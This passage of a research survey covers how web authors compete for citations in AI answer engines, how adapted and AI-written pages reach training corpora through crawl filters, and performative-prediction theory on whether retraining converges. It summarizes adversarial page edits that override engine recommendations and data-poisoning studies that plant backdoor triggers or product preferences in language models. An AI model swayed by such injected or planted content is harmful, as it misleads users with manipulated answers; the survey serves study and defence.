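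The guarantee fails when the engine uses only some of the pages (k < n). A potential can exist only if any two authors affect each other's incentives equally. They don't when one author's page is retrieved and the other's isn't, because only the retrieved page changes the answer. Dekel and colleagues construct a cycle of eight profitable edits among three authors when the engine uses two of their pages. Real answer engines also use only some of the pages, retrieving at most a few dozen from the whole web.

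The model probably understates the instability that retrieval causes. It lets unretrieved pages receive a share of the citations, but in Chen and Koudas's data, ChatGPT cited only pages it had retrieved. If unretrieved pages got none, an author's payoff would jump each time their page crossed the retrieval cutoff, and such jumps prevent an equilibrium under winner-takes-all.

### Stability against relevance

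To estimate how often authors would fall into a cycle, Dekel and colleagues simulated five authors, with λ at 0.5, β at 1 and pages described by two coordinates. They ran 500 simulations for each setting, drawing the question and the original pages at random each time. At each step, the program picked an author who could gain from an edit and made the best edit from a fixed list of directions and distances. A run ended when no author could gain more than 0.000001 from an edit, or after 1,000 steps.

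Authors almost never settled under winner-takes-all. Under softmax and the linear rule, they settled in every run in which the engine used all five pages, whatever weight the pages had in the answer. When the engine used fewer pages, some runs failed to settle, and the proportion that settled increased with the number of pages used, k.

Yet the rules under which authors settled often served users worse. The researchers measured relevance by how close the answer was to the question and how close the cited pages were to the answer. Winner-takes-all scored better on both for most settings of α. Its answers were less relevant than those of the other rules when the answer was a plain average of all five pages, without the model's belief. Authors did worst under winner-takes-all because their pages drifted furthest from the originals.

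A small calculation suggests that authors settle under the softmax and linear rules partly because they have little to compete for, which is also why they do little to make their pages more relevant. Suppose one page matches the answer exactly and the other four are each at a distance of 0.2, slightly more than the average distance between two random points. Winner-takes-all gives the matching page all the citations. Softmax with β = 1 gives it 23% and the linear rule 24%, compared with 20% for an equal split.

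The trade-off may therefore come more from weak rewards than from stability itself. In their search-engine simulations, Madmon and colleagues also tried softmax with β at 5 and 10, and all runs settled. Users got more relevant results on average than under winner-takes-all, where relevance collapsed each time the publishers retreated. Dekel and colleagues tested β only up to 2, and the relevance of citations was still rising there. A sharper softmax might match winner-takes-all on relevance and still settle in most cases. However, cycles are possible at high β, and nobody has measured how common they would be in an answer engine.

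### Settling on something worse

An equilibrium can also be bad for everyone in it. Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2024), in *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*, studied adversarial edits, which are meant to override a model's judgement instead of informing it. They published pages for four competing fictitious products, asked Bing Copilot and Perplexity to recommend one, and varied how many of the pages contained an attack. An author who was not yet attacking gained by starting, however many rivals already were. But as more authors attacked, the engines recommended all the products less often than when nobody did. Claude 3 Opus, the model behind Perplexity in this test, often refused to recommend anything when the pages contained several attacks.

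This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting but all do worse when everyone defects. Unlike the makers' game, it has a stable outcome, in which every author attacks. In the model of Dekel and colleagues, citation shares always add up to 1, so authors as a group can lose only through drift. In this game, they lose when the engine stops recommending products, because that leaves less for all of them to share.

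The experiment is over two years old, and current engines may react differently to the same attacks. Nestaas and colleagues also controlled all the competing pages and told the engines to search their site. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey, concludes that such tests do not establish an equilibrium on the organic web. It also mentions a model by Hu (2025) in which attackers meet repeatedly and, under some conditions, can benefit from restraint.

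Authors are also under pressure to make ordinary edits when their rivals do. In *Beyond the Vacuum*, Sourirajan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took 1,000 questions with five pages each and edited between zero and four of a page's rivals. An unedited page's share of the answer, weighted by position, was 20.03 with no edited rivals and averaged 17.99 across all five conditions. With four edited rivals, even a page that had received one of the standard edits scored lower than an unedited page with no edited rivals.

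Sourirajan and colleagues then trained a model to read the rivals' pages and choose a combination of edits in response. Its score was 32.62 without competition and fell by only 11.4% when all four rivals had edited. Authors therefore have good reason to react to one another, as better-response dynamics assumes. But the rivals could not respond, so the test covers only one turn of the game. The edits also lowered an automated rating of faithfulness to the original source from 8.29 for unedited pages to 4.90, though the rating can't distinguish invented claims from true additions.

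Xu, Guo and Xiong (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Generative Engine*, simulated something closer to a repeated contest. A supplier used AutoGEO to rewrite shopping pages over five rounds, while the engine updated a warning against manipulation. After the early rounds, both the pages and the answers were worse than they would have been without rewriting, and the pages had accumulated unsupported claims. A mathematical version of the game can approach what Xu and colleagues call an inert outcome, in which further moves by either side change little and useful content no longer improves. The simulation has one supplier and a defense that adapts, so it does not show what competing authors would do against a fixed engine. It does show language models producing a decline in quality that a game that represents pages as points cannot capture, because a page with an invented battery life and a page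 with a measured one are about the same thing and could occupy the same point.

### How far the game resembles the web

Authors in the game know the question and the attribution rule, and can calculate how any edit would change their share of citations. Real authors have to infer this from answers that vary from day to day. The smallest gain in the eight-edit cycle is less than 0.7% of all citations. An author who already had a third of the citations would need tens of thousands of answers before and after the edit to distinguish such a gain from chance. Some cycles could therefore stop because authors can't tell which edits help. The makers' cycle would continue, because a maker's share jumps from zero to a half, and about a hundred answers would be enough to notice that. Dekel and colleagues leave open whether less informed authors settle more easily.

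Language models have also made rewriting easier. The game penalizes drifting from the original message, not the labor of editing, but the simulations give some idea of what happens when authors have little reason to hold back. When λ was lowered to 0.01, authors took longer to settle but still did so under softmax and the linear rule, at least when the engine used every page. Adding authors also slowed settling, with the number of steps rising roughly in proportion to the number of authors.

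Two coordinates are very few for a page, since search engines typically represent text with hundreds. When Dekel and colleagues added more, the same rules settled and kept their ranking, but the differences in relevance shrank. They suspect that their measure of distance may be partly responsible. The size of the trade-off in a real search engine is unknown.

A real page also has to serve many questions, which the game leaves out. An edit that brings the headphone page closer to a question about long flights may take it further from one about running. The game also leaves out engines that prefer varied sources. *Stability in Competitive Search with Results Diversification* analyzed two common ways of diversifying search results and found that either can leave publishers without an equilibrium. But when engines rank by relevance alone, publishers tend to copy whatever ranked highly before.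 A designer may therefore have to choose between a web that keeps changing and one in which pages grow alike.

The model's belief z stays fixed throughout the game. Under the linear rule, authors move their pages towards z, and a developer who retrains on those pages would move z towards the pages. How far z moves depends first on how many of the changed pages reach the training set.

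## How much of the changed web reaches the next model

A developer who retrains on the web uses only a fraction of it. A crawler copies pages, and software extracts their text. The developer then removes duplicates, filters for quality and decides how much weight each source gets. Each of these steps can raise or lower the share of adapted pages in the training data. Commercial developers disclose little about what they collect, so the best evidence comes from projects that publish their methods.

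### From the server to the corpus

Visokay and colleagues counted an average of 2.74 billion page captures per Common Crawl snapshot between 2019 and August 2026. The snapshots leave out pages behind a login and sites that block crawlers. *Anti-AI in the Wild* reports that by July 2025 more than a million customers of Cloudflare, a company that relays traffic for websites, had chosen to block AI crawlers. An author who wants models to repeat a page has no reason to block crawlers, so blocking probably leaves adapted pages with a larger share of what crawlers can collect.

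Extraction reduces each page to its main text. The pipeline for *CuraWeb* (2026), a dataset built from twelve years of Common Crawl, discards headers, footers and advertisements. This step also removes some of the changes web authors make to improve retrieval. The edits that helped most in Kim and colleagues' test included page descriptions and machine-readable labels, which probably drop out because they sit outside the main text, while rewritten body text remains.

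Removing duplicates shrinks the collection most. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that deleting exact copies cut 245 billion pages to 97 billion. For *CuraWeb*, the same step cut 184.9 billion documents to 41.4 billion, and a blocklist of spam and adult sites then removed about 5% of those. Deduplication keeps one copy of each text, so it doesn't remove pages with unique text, and these figures don't mean that any given page has a one-in-four chance of surviving.

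Many developers also remove near-copies. In *Olmo 3* (2025), an openly documented model whose pipeline began with 252.6 billion documents, the developers kept the most recently crawled version. If the headphone maker changes a few lines of its page, the adapted version therefore replaces the original in the training set, though both may stay if it rewrites the page completely. Because the matching compares wording, an author who has a model phrase the same claim in a dozen ways can expect most of the versions to count as separate documents.

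Simple rules then remove pages that are too short, too repetitive or too full of symbols. *Anti-AI in the Wild* shows that such rules do little to filter out incorrect text. The researchers collected code from a service that feeds deliberately faulty material to crawlers, and found errors in 66.5% of a sample they checked by hand. Yet 93.6% of the service's code passed a public filtering pipeline, compared with 95.0% of ordinary GitHub code. The test covered only code, but such rules would not catch an invented battery life either.

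### The quality filter as a classifier

Developers usually train a classifier to pick out the better pages from what is left. This puts web authors back in the game that Hardt and colleagues described, with a place in the training set as the reward. Two open datasets from 2024, FineWeb-Edu and DCLM, set the pattern. FineWeb-Edu's classifier rates how educational a page is. DCLM's classifier learned to separate good examples from ordinary web text. According to *Gaperon* (2025), those good examples were instruction data generated by a language model and popular posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms.

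Later pipelines kept the method. *GneissWeb* (2025) combined the DCLM classifier with its own, trained on synthetic text and on pages that a language model had rated as educational. The Beam team trained separate classifiers for English prose, science and code, and used none for mathematics.

Such classifiers give higher scores to text that resembles their good examples. *Gaperon* showed this by mixing questions from standard AI benchmarks into a large body of web text and having several classifiers rank everything. The DCLM classifier ranked the benchmark questions higher than any other classifier tested did, and FineWeb-Edu's also ranked them high. Nobody had written the questions to please a filter, but they resembled the text the classifiers had learned to prefer.

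Adapted pages may benefit in the same way. AutoGEO's rules, such as comprehensive coverage and step-by-step instructions, are close to the style of DCLM's good examples. A sales page disguised as an independent buyer's guide explains more than the plain product page it replaced, so the filter may well score it higher, even if the manipulator doesn't know the filter exists.

An author could also write a page to pass the filter, because some of these classifiers are public and anyone can use them to score a page before publishing it. Few authors have much reason to do this, though, because influencing a model through its training data is slow and the effect is hard to observe.

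Older models influence the filter too. *Train a Unified Multimodal Data Quality Classifier with Synthetic Data* (2025) reports that the quality classifier for Llama 3 was trained on scores from Llama 2. Such a classifier may give higher scores to text in the style of an earlier model. If so, the model-written share λ would be higher in the training set than on the web, and part of the loop would run through the developer's own tools, even if no web author adapted to models.

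Finally, the developer decides how much each source counts. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) note that developers often give Wikipedia extra weight. A sentence there can count for more than the same sentence on a company's website, so web authors have a reason to place their claims on sites that developers trust.

### What fraction gets through

No one seems to have published a measurement of how often adapted pages survive all these steps. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. It studies comments that an outsider might plant on other people's websites. The researchers worked on stored copies of pages from Common Crawl rather than live sites, and ran them through filters from the *Olmo 3* pipeline.

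| Step | Share that passes |
|---|---|
| The page has a comment section | 3.4% |
| Extraction keeps the comment | 71.9% |
| The page passes the rules on length, symbols and repetition | 28.8% |
| The page passes the English-language filter | 40.4% |
| The page passes the quality classifier | 47.1% |
| All steps together | 0.13% |

The final figure is much too low for the headphone maker, which edits its own page and doesn't need a comment section. The last three filters together let through 5.5% of pages, but that rate is also too low for an English page, because one of the filters removes pages in other languages. If the other two passed English pages at the same rate as other pages, about 14% would get through (0.288 × 0.471).

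Graf and colleagues also compared planted comments with the real ones they replaced. Pages with the real comments passed the filters 7.2% of the time, and they concluded that the planted text made no significant difference. But the planted comments averaged only 37.5 words, and the filters work on whole pages. Fully rewritten pages could pass much more or much less often than the originals. This would be fairly easy to measure, since researchers have produced thousands of pairs of original and rewritten pages in GEO experiments and could run both versions through a public pipeline.

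Some developers also have a language model rewrite pages before training. Graf and colleagues tested this and found that rewriting removed planted gibberish but preserved about two thirds of planted claims, which look like content worth keeping when they are written in fluent prose.

### How much of the crawl is AI-written

AI-written text is easier to measure than adapted pages. Visokay and colleagues have measured it most thoroughly, sampling 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots, the last from August 2026. To cover the few very prominent sites, they sorted domains into six tiers by how many links each receives from other well-linked domains and sampled every tier. They then weighted the results to match the whole crawl. They counted only pages with at least 500 characters of main text, which make up 58% of all captures.

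Detectors flag some human text and miss some AI-written text, so the raw share of flagged pages is misleading. Pages from before 2022 reveal the rate of false alarms, because language models had written almost none of them. Open Pangram, the main detector in the study, flagged 4.5% of the English-only pages from that period. Texts of known origin reveal the misses, and on one such collection the detector caught 72% of the fully AI-written English texts. Suppose that a detector with these error rates flags 25% of pages. If p is the true share, then

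0.25 = 0.72p + 0.045(1 − p)

and p is about 30%. Visokay and colleagues used a more elaborate version of this calculation, in which the error rates differ between languages and types of page and the uncertainty about them carries over into the result.

By one estimate, about 24% of web pages contained AI-written text in August 2026, with a 95% interval of 22.9% to 24.4%. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between February 2023 and January 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

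Most of the growth in AI-written text came from little-known sites. The two least linked tiers hold about 70% of pages and contributed 79% of the increase since December 2021. The share of AI-written text was 27.5% in the least linked tier, which includes small businesses, local organizations and personal sites, and 11.6% in the most linked tier, which includes WordPress.org, the Internet Archive and the European Union. Adjusting for language, page length and type of domain barely changes the gap (26.7% against 11.1%). AI-written text was also more common on .com pages (29.5%) than on .gov pages (5.8%), and on English-only pages (32.8%) than on pages without any English (17.0%). A small company selling headphones on an English-only .com site would be in the higher group for links, domain and language.

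The true uncertainty is probably wider than the 1.5-point interval. By the study's estimates, its second detector did about as well as chance on web pages, so the result depends heavily on Open Pangram. Open Pangram's miss rate for AI-written text comes from test collections, mostly with text from 2023 models. If it misses more text from current models, the true share is higher than estimated.

### Why other counts differ

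*How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center study, reports a much lower total than *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, which the marketing firm Graphite published in May 2026. Graphite counts an article only if most of its text appears to be AI-written or AI-assisted, as Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) explains, so a looser definition does not explain its higher figure.

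| Study | Pages counted | Share with AI-written text |
|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | All languages, at least 500 characters of main text | 24% (August 2026) |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages | 10% (July 2026) |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages dated after ChatGPT's release | 35% (July 2026) |
| Graphite | New English articles of at least 100 words | 50% (first quarter of 2026) |

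The spread comes mainly from the age of the pages. A crawl contains many pages from before ChatGPT, which lower the overall share of pages with AI-written text however much of it people publish now. For example, suppose new pages replace a fifth of the web each year, half of the new pages contain AI-written text, and the overall share starts at 10%. The overall share then rises by 0.2 × (50 − 10) = 8 points in the first year and 6.4 in the second, and it keeps moving towards 50% even though the share among new pages stays the same.

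So the total could have kept rising even though Graphite's figure has been flat since early 2025. But by this arithmetic the total's growth would slow over time, whereas Visokay and colleagues found that it sped up, so new articles can't be the whole explanation. Other kinds of page, such as those of small businesses, probably contributed, as did old pages whose owners had a model revise them. Graphite suspects that its figure levelled off because AI-written articles do poorly in search.

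Bestvater and colleagues found 10% on English pages and Visokay and colleagues found 32.8%, although both sampled whole snapshots of the same archive and used the same detector. Page age therefore doesn't explain the gap. Bestvater and colleagues did not correct for detector errors, but this explains only a little of the difference. The detector flagged about 1% of their pages from before ChatGPT existed, and correcting for that false-alarm rate and the 72% catch rate above raises their 10% to about 13%. They also set the detector to flag fewer pages and included short pages, on which AI-written text is rarer, but it is unclear how much each choice matters. Their figure of 35% for recent pages has a different weakness, because only 10% to 15% of the pages in each snapshot carried a date.

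### Share and influence

The loop depends on λ, the model-written share of the training set. All of these studies measured the model-written share of the web instead, and the two can differ considerably. Visokay and colleagues estimate that AI-written text appears on 30.2% of pages with 300 words or more and on 15.2% of pages with fewer than 150. Longer pages contribute more words to the crawl, so the AI-written share of its text is probably above 24%. Filtering may then raise or lower that share.

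Even if we knew λ exactly, it would be a poor measure of what a model learns. Pages where a model only corrected the grammar raise λ without changing any facts. A few hundred adapted pages about an obscure product have almost no effect on λ, but they may make up most of the next model's training data about that product.

Experiments show that planted text can change a model's behavior even when it is a tiny share of the training text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* that about 250 planted documents were enough to make a model produce gibberish whenever its prompt contained a particular phrase. This held for models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest model, the planted documents made up 0.00016%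 of the training text.

The same number of documents may not be enough to change what a model learns about a widely documented subject. A trigger phrase has no ordinary use, so nothing else in the training text contradicts the planted documents. If 250 pages give the battery life of a famous brand's headphones as 40 hours, the training text may also contain thousands of reviews that give it as 20. The proportion of pages that give 40 hours should then matter as well as their number. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behavior takes more documents. They also did not test whether the behavior survives fine-tuning, the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant.

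Other researchers have planted beliefs directly, with mixed results. Zhang and colleagues made 0.1% of their models' training text favor one product over another, or a false statement over a true one. The models, of up to 7 billion parameters, leaned towards the planted answers even after fine-tuning. But that 0.1% was 100 million tokens, roughly 240 times as much text as Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. Zhang and colleagues did not look for the smallest amount that would shift a belief.

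Graf and colleagues planted smaller amounts of text about pairs of well-known companies, such as Boeing and Airbus. When 0.001% of the training text favored one company, a model with 1.3 billion parameters preferred that company in 63.7% of test comparisons, compared with 52.5% for a model without planted text. Fine-tuning reduced the difference from 11.2 points to 2.3. With a hundred times as much planted text, the difference after fine-tuning was still only 2.6 points. Gaps that small could be due to chance, since there were 20 test questions for each pair of companies. It is not clear why more of the effect lasted in Zhang and colleagues' larger models.

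### The strength of the link to model weights

How much adapted text a training set contains depends on two numbers. Let q be the adapted share of the crawled pages, and let k be how many times as often an adapted page passes the filters as any other page. The adapted share of the training set is then

kq / (1 − q + kq)

If q is 5%, this comes to 9.5% when k is 2 and 2.6% when k is 0.5. Nobody appears to have measured k. The closest figure for q is 8.90%, from Chu and colleagues, but it covers pages retrieved by searches, so it is probably too high for the whole crawl.

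There is little doubt that adapted pages can influence the next model, since crawlers collect them, public filters check form far more than truth, and planted text can change a model's preferences. The strength of this influence probably varies a great deal between subjects. Adapted pages about a famous brand compete with much other text, but a small headphone maker may have written or paid for most of the pages that mention it, leaving the next model little else to learn from. Graf and colleagues make a similar point about languages with little text online, where an attacker could more easily supply a large part of the total.

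The size of the effect in current commercial models is unknown. The pretraining experiments used models of at most 13 billion parameters, and their planted text was meant to instill a behavior or a preference, whereas most adapted pages are meant to win citations. No one seems to have run the direct test, which is to train one model on a crawl and another on the same crawl without its adapted pages, then compare their answers. The theory of retraining doesn't need that measurement, because it treats the strength of the feedback as a variable and is used to work out how weak the feedback must be for successive models to converge.

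## When retraining settles under weak feedback

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020), the paper that founded the field, showed how weak the feedback from models to data must be for retraining to settle. It assumes that each round of retraining finds the exact best model for the newest data. If G(θ) is the best model for the data that result from deploying model θ, retraining goes from θ to G(θ), then to G(G(θ)), and so on. At a stable point, G(θ) = θ.

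### The theorem

The theorem has three conditions. First, the loss must be γ-strongly convex. Plotted against the model's parameters, it forms a bowl whose slope grows by at least γ per unit of distance from the bottom, so any set of data has exactly one best model. Second, the loss must be L-smooth (the paper writes β for L), meaning its slope changes by at most L when the parameters or the data move by one unit. A small change in the data therefore tilts the bowl only slightly.

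Third, the distribution map must have a limited sensitivity ε, meaning that changing the parameters by one unit moves the data by at most ε units. This ε is unrelated to the small gains that authors ignored in the citation game. Perdomo and colleagues measure the movement by the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance that data points must be moved to turn one distribution into the other.

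If ε is below γ/L, there is exactly one stable point, and retraining approaches it from any starting model. Each round multiplies the distance to that point by at most εL/γ. If this factor is 0.5, ten rounds remove at least 99.9% of the initial distance. If it is 0.9, removing 90% can take 22 rounds, or 22 years for a developer who retrains once a year.

The proof compares two models that are a distance d apart. By the limit on sensitivity, the data that follow their deployment differ by at most εd. Now take the best model for the second set of data. It sits at the bottom of the bowl for those data, where the slope is zero. On the first set of data, smoothness keeps the slope at the same place to at most L × εd. But by strong convexity, the slope at a distance r from the bottom is at least γr. If r is the distance between the two retrained models, then

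γr ≤ Lεd, and so r ≤ (εL/γ) × d

When εL/γ is below 1, each round of retraining therefore shrinks the distance between any two models to at most εL/γ times what it was. Banach's fixed-point theorem then implies that retraining leaves exactly one model unchanged and converges to it from any starting model.

A model that consists of one number shows the threshold at work. Suppose the model gives a figure θ and web pages respond by giving 10 + εθ. With squared error as the loss, the best next model repeats the pages' figure:

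θ(t+1) = 10 + εθ(t)

For squared error, L and γ are equal, so the theorem requires ε to be below 1.

| Round | Model's figure when ε = 0.5 | Model's figure when ε = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 15 | 22 |
| 3 | 17.5 | 36.4 |
| 4 | 18.75 | 53.7 |
| 5 | 19.4 | 74.4 |

When ε is 0.5, the figure approaches 20, which is stable because 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 20. The battery example at the start settled at 30 because it has the same form, with 15 in place of 10. When ε is 1.2, the figure grows without limit. A stable point still exists at −50, but each round multiplies the model's distance from it by 1.2. Real headphone makers would stop raising their claims before shoppers found them ridiculous, so a response this strong could hold only over a limited range.

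Developers never find the exact best model, but retraining can still settle. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe later work on models that learn from samples in small steps. These models converged under the same limit on ε, whether the developer deployed after every step or only after many. Training for many steps between deployments needed more data but fewer deployments, and it converged faster than deploying after every step when feedback was stronger. Language model developers already train this way, processing trillions of tokens between releases.

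### When a condition fails

Perdomo and colleagues show that the guarantee fails if any of the conditions is dropped. The recursion above shows this for excessive sensitivity. To show why the loss must be bowl-shaped, they use a parameter θ between −1 and 1, data equal to εθ, and a loss proportional to the data times the parameter. For fixed data, this loss is a straight line, so the best model is always at one end of the range. If the current model is slightly above 0, the next is −1, then 1, and retraining alternates between the two forever, however small ε is. A loss with a sharp corner can also make retraining alternate. In their example, with ε at 0.1, the model alternates between 2 and −5.

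If the outcome changes abruptly with the model's prediction, there may be no stable point. Suppose a model predicts a number between 0 and 1, and the outcome is 0 if the prediction is at least one half and 1 otherwise. Every prediction is then wrong by at least one half, and repeated retraining makes the predictions alternate between 0 and 1 forever.

If the web's response to a model has no jumps, a stable point is easier to guarantee than convergence. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner trace this idea to 1954, when the economists Grunberg and Modigliani, and separately Simon, found that a published forecast can come true even though people react to it, if the outcome depends continuously on the forecast. On a square plot of outcome against forecast, an unbroken curve from the left edge to the right edge must meet the diagonal, where the outcome equals the forecast. This argument proves that a stable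 point exists, but not that retraining will reach it.

Retraining can also converge when the theorem's condition is not met. Perdomo and colleagues simulated a bank that retrains a credit model while loan applicants adjust three of their ten recorded features. By the constants they report, the theorem's threshold for ε was below 0.03. Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020) adapted this simulation in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, and retraining converged with ε at 25. The theorem covers the worst response of a given strength, and the simulated applicants' response disrupted retraining much less than that.

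### Why the optimal model is not the stable one

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin. A feature X is either 1 or −1, and the model predicts that the chance of heads is ½ + θX. The actual chance is ½ + μX + εθX, where μ is the bias from the feature alone and εθ is the bias the prediction adds. The loss is squared error.

Retraining sets θ to the bias in the data, μ + εθ, so the stable point is μ/(1 − ε). The optimal point is μ/(1 − 2ε). The table shows both for μ = 0.1 and ε = 0.2 when X = 1.

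| | Stable model | Optimal model |
|---|---|---|
| θ | 0.125 | 0.167 |
| Predicted chance of heads | 62.5% | 66.7% |
| Actual chance of heads | 62.5% | 63.3% |
| Average loss | 0.2344 | 0.2333 |

The optimal model overstates how lopsided the coin is, but its loss is lower than the stable model's because its prediction makes the coin more lopsided and so easier to predict. This gain slightly outweighs the error in the prediction. As in the battery example, retraining would lead from the optimal model back to the stable one.

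Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call these two ways of lowering the loss "learning," which fits the data as they are, and "steering," which changes the data to make them easier to fit. A language model's loss is lower when the next word is easier to predict. Suppose a developer chose between models by their loss on the web that followed their release. A model whose answers rewarded formulaic pages would have an advantage, because authors would write more of these predictable pages. This is an inference from the theory, and no study covered here reports a developer choosing models this way. Ordinary retraining takes the crawl as given, so it does not favor such a model for its effect on the web, although pages may grow alike for other reasons.

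Steering can also help readers. In the battery example, the optimal figure of 26 hours limited the exaggeration and was closer to the true 20 than the stable figure of 30 was.

When feedback is weak, a stable model must be close to an optimal one. Perdomo and colleagues prove that the distance between them is at most 2εK/γ, where K is the fastest rate at which the loss changes with the data. This limit grows with ε, and in the worst cases later researchers have constructed, a stable model has the highest loss of any model when each is measured on the data its own deployment produces. A developer would find this hard to notice because, as Kehrenberg and colleagues point out, checking for stability takes only the data from one deployment, while checking for optimality requires knowing what data every other model would have produced.

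### Authors who respond in jumps

The loan applicants in the simulation respond smoothly to changes in the model. Their benefit rises steadily with their score, and the cost of changing their features rises with the square of the change, so each applicant shifts their features in proportion to the model's parameters. Authors who compete for more space in an answer respond similarly. But authors who compete to be included at all face a threshold, so a small change in the model may lead an author to abandon a large edit that was barely worth making.

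The earlier example with a citation threshold of 70 shows how large these jumps can be. Authors paid $100 for each point they raised a page, and a citation was worth $2,000, so pages that started between 50 and 70 all rose to 70. If retraining raises the threshold to 71, an author whose page started at 50.5 would have to pay $2,050, which is more than the citation is worth. The author stops editing, and the page drops from 70 back to 50.5.

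The total can still change gradually if authors differ. Suppose the original scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100. When the threshold rises by one point, 1% of pages fall back by 19.5 points on average, 19% rise by one point, and another 1% rise by half a point on average to meet the new threshold. Across all pages, the average movement is

0.01 × 19.5 + 0.19 × 1 + 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.39 points

So the web as a whole has a sensitivity of about 0.4 to the threshold, even though single pages jump by almost 20 points.

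This smoothing weakens when authors resemble one another. If half of all pages started between 50 and 51, the same change in the threshold would move the average page by almost 10 points. Shared tools could cause such bunching, because pages rewritten by the same model may end up with similar scores. Nobody appears to have tested how smooth the combined response of real authors is. That response is also definite only if the attribution rule lets authors settle between one model and the next.

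### Authors who respond late

Some web authors will still be writing for last year's model, whereas the basic theory assumes that everyone responds to the current one at once. Brown and colleagues model this delay by dividing the population into k equal groups, where the first responds to the current model, the second to the previous one, and so on. They prove that retraining still converges whenever ε is below γ/L, but more slowly. With two groups and ε at 0.5, the model's figure in the recursion is 18.2 after five rounds instead of 19.4, and it still approaches 20.

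In a simulation with three groups of loan applicants, the group that adapted fastest got about 2.4% more favorable predictions than the slowest over the first ten rounds. The difference disappeared as the model settled. Web authors who follow each release closely could have a similar advantage while the releases keep changing.

Old pages also stay online. Brown and colleagues model this as a mixture in which a share δ of the data responds to the current model and the rest carries over from the previous round. If a fifth of pages are new each round, the recursion with ε at 0.5 still approaches 20, but the remaining distance shrinks by 10% per round instead of 50%. An archive of old pages therefore slows convergence without changing the stable point. It also slows divergence. With ε at 1.2, the distance from the stable point grows by 4% per round instead of 20%.

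Their general result allows the next round's pages to depend in any limited way on the current pages as well as on the model. Authors who copy a successful rival create this kind of dependence. Convergence is then certain only if

ε(1 + L/γ) < 1

where ε now limits both influences. For squared error, this halves the threshold from 1 to ½. The reason is that a model trained on the current pages carries the same information as the pages themselves, so the next round feels it twice. But the general condition is stricter than many cases need. It does not cover the example with a fifth of new pages, because the four fifths that carry over already exceed the limit, and yet that example converges.

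### Language models are neural networks

The original theorem requires a loss that is bowl-shaped as a function of the model's parameters. A neural network's loss has many valleys, so the theorem doesn't apply to any current language model. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel, 2023) avoids this problem by analyzing the loss as a function of the model's predictions, where squared error is bowl-shaped for any kind of model. It also assumes that the data depend on the model only through its predictions. This assumption suits web authors, who see a model's answers but not its parameters and would write the same pages for two networks that always gave the same answers.

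In exchange, the limit on how much the data can change in response to the model becomes stricter. Mofakhami and colleagues measure this change with the χ² divergence, which compares how probable each data point is before and after the change. It is infinite if one model leads to pages that could never appear under another. They show that this strictness is necessary, because with the earth mover's distance, retraining can alternate between two models forever at any value of ε.

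The theorem's guarantee depends on the set of models the developer can choose from. If the average of any two available models is also available, retraining converges to a single set of predictions. Networks of a fixed size generally lack this property, but retraining them gets close to a stable point under a condition twice as strict. How close depends on how well the network can approximate the best possible predictor.

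They tested the theory on loan data with a network that had six hidden units. They replaced each rejected applicant's changeable features with another applicant's, and set the chance of rejection to the model's prediction plus a constant. The theory guarantees that retraining settles near a stable point if the constant is above 0.67, and it did settle when the constant was 0.7 and when it was 0.9. But even at 0.7, every applicant had at least a 70% chance of rejection whatever the model predicted, so the test covers only weak feedback.

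These results don't cover language models. The guarantee for neural networks assumes squared error, but language models train on log loss, which rises more and more steeply as the predicted probability of the correct word approaches zero. Mofakhami and colleagues also leave open what happens when people respond to decisions based on a prediction, such as whether to cite a page.

### A guarantee for any response

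*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) drops every assumption about how people respond. Its result uses regret, a measure from the study of algorithms that learn round by round. Suppose a developer deploys T models in turn and adds up the loss of each on the data that followed its deployment. Regret is the difference between this total and the total loss of the best single model on the same data. An algorithm has low regret if its average regret per round, Regret/T, approaches zero as T grows.

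Farina and Perdomo prove that low regret makes the collection of past models stable. A developer can answer each user with one of the T models, chosen at random. On the data this mixture produces, no single model would improve on the mixture's average loss by more than Regret/T. Regret already compares the models with the best alternative on the data the developer saw, so the only remaining step in the proof is to account for the difference between those data and the average over all data the developer might have seen. These differences cancel out on average because the developer fixes each model before its data arrive.

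This stability is weaker than the kind in the original theorem. It applies to the mixture, so the latest model, which is the one developers usually deploy, may still be far from stable. In the example of the jumping response, if the developer starts at 0 and retrains each time on all the data so far instead of only the newest, the models run 0, 1, 0.5, 0.33, 0.5, 0.4, 0.5, 0.43, and approach one half, while the outcomes keep switching between 0 and 1. The mixture is nearly stable because no fixed number would do better on such data. On the web, authors could rewrite their pages after every release, and the mixture of models would still count as stable.

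The result supports the common practice of keeping old crawls in the training set. For a strongly convex loss, retraining on all past data has low regret, and the bound on instability falls in proportion to (ln T + 1)/T. The bound drops to 33% of its initial value after ten models and 5.6% after 100, which is slow for developers who release a few major models a year.

Farina and Perdomo's result also covers several developers at once. Web authors write for ChatGPT, Gemini and other engines together, so each developer's data depend on its rivals' models. An earlier theorem by Narang and colleagues requires the squares of the developers' εL/γ values to add up to less than 1, so at most three developers with a value of 0.5 each can meet the condition. Farina and Perdomo's result requires only low regret from each developer, and it extends to data that depend on the whole history of models.

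But Farina and Perdomo's regret bounds are all for algorithms that need a convex loss, so the guarantee does not yet cover language models. They also leave open when stable models have a low loss. The comparison with a single alternative model holds the data fixed, without accounting for how web authors would have responded to that alternative.

### How strong the feedback might be

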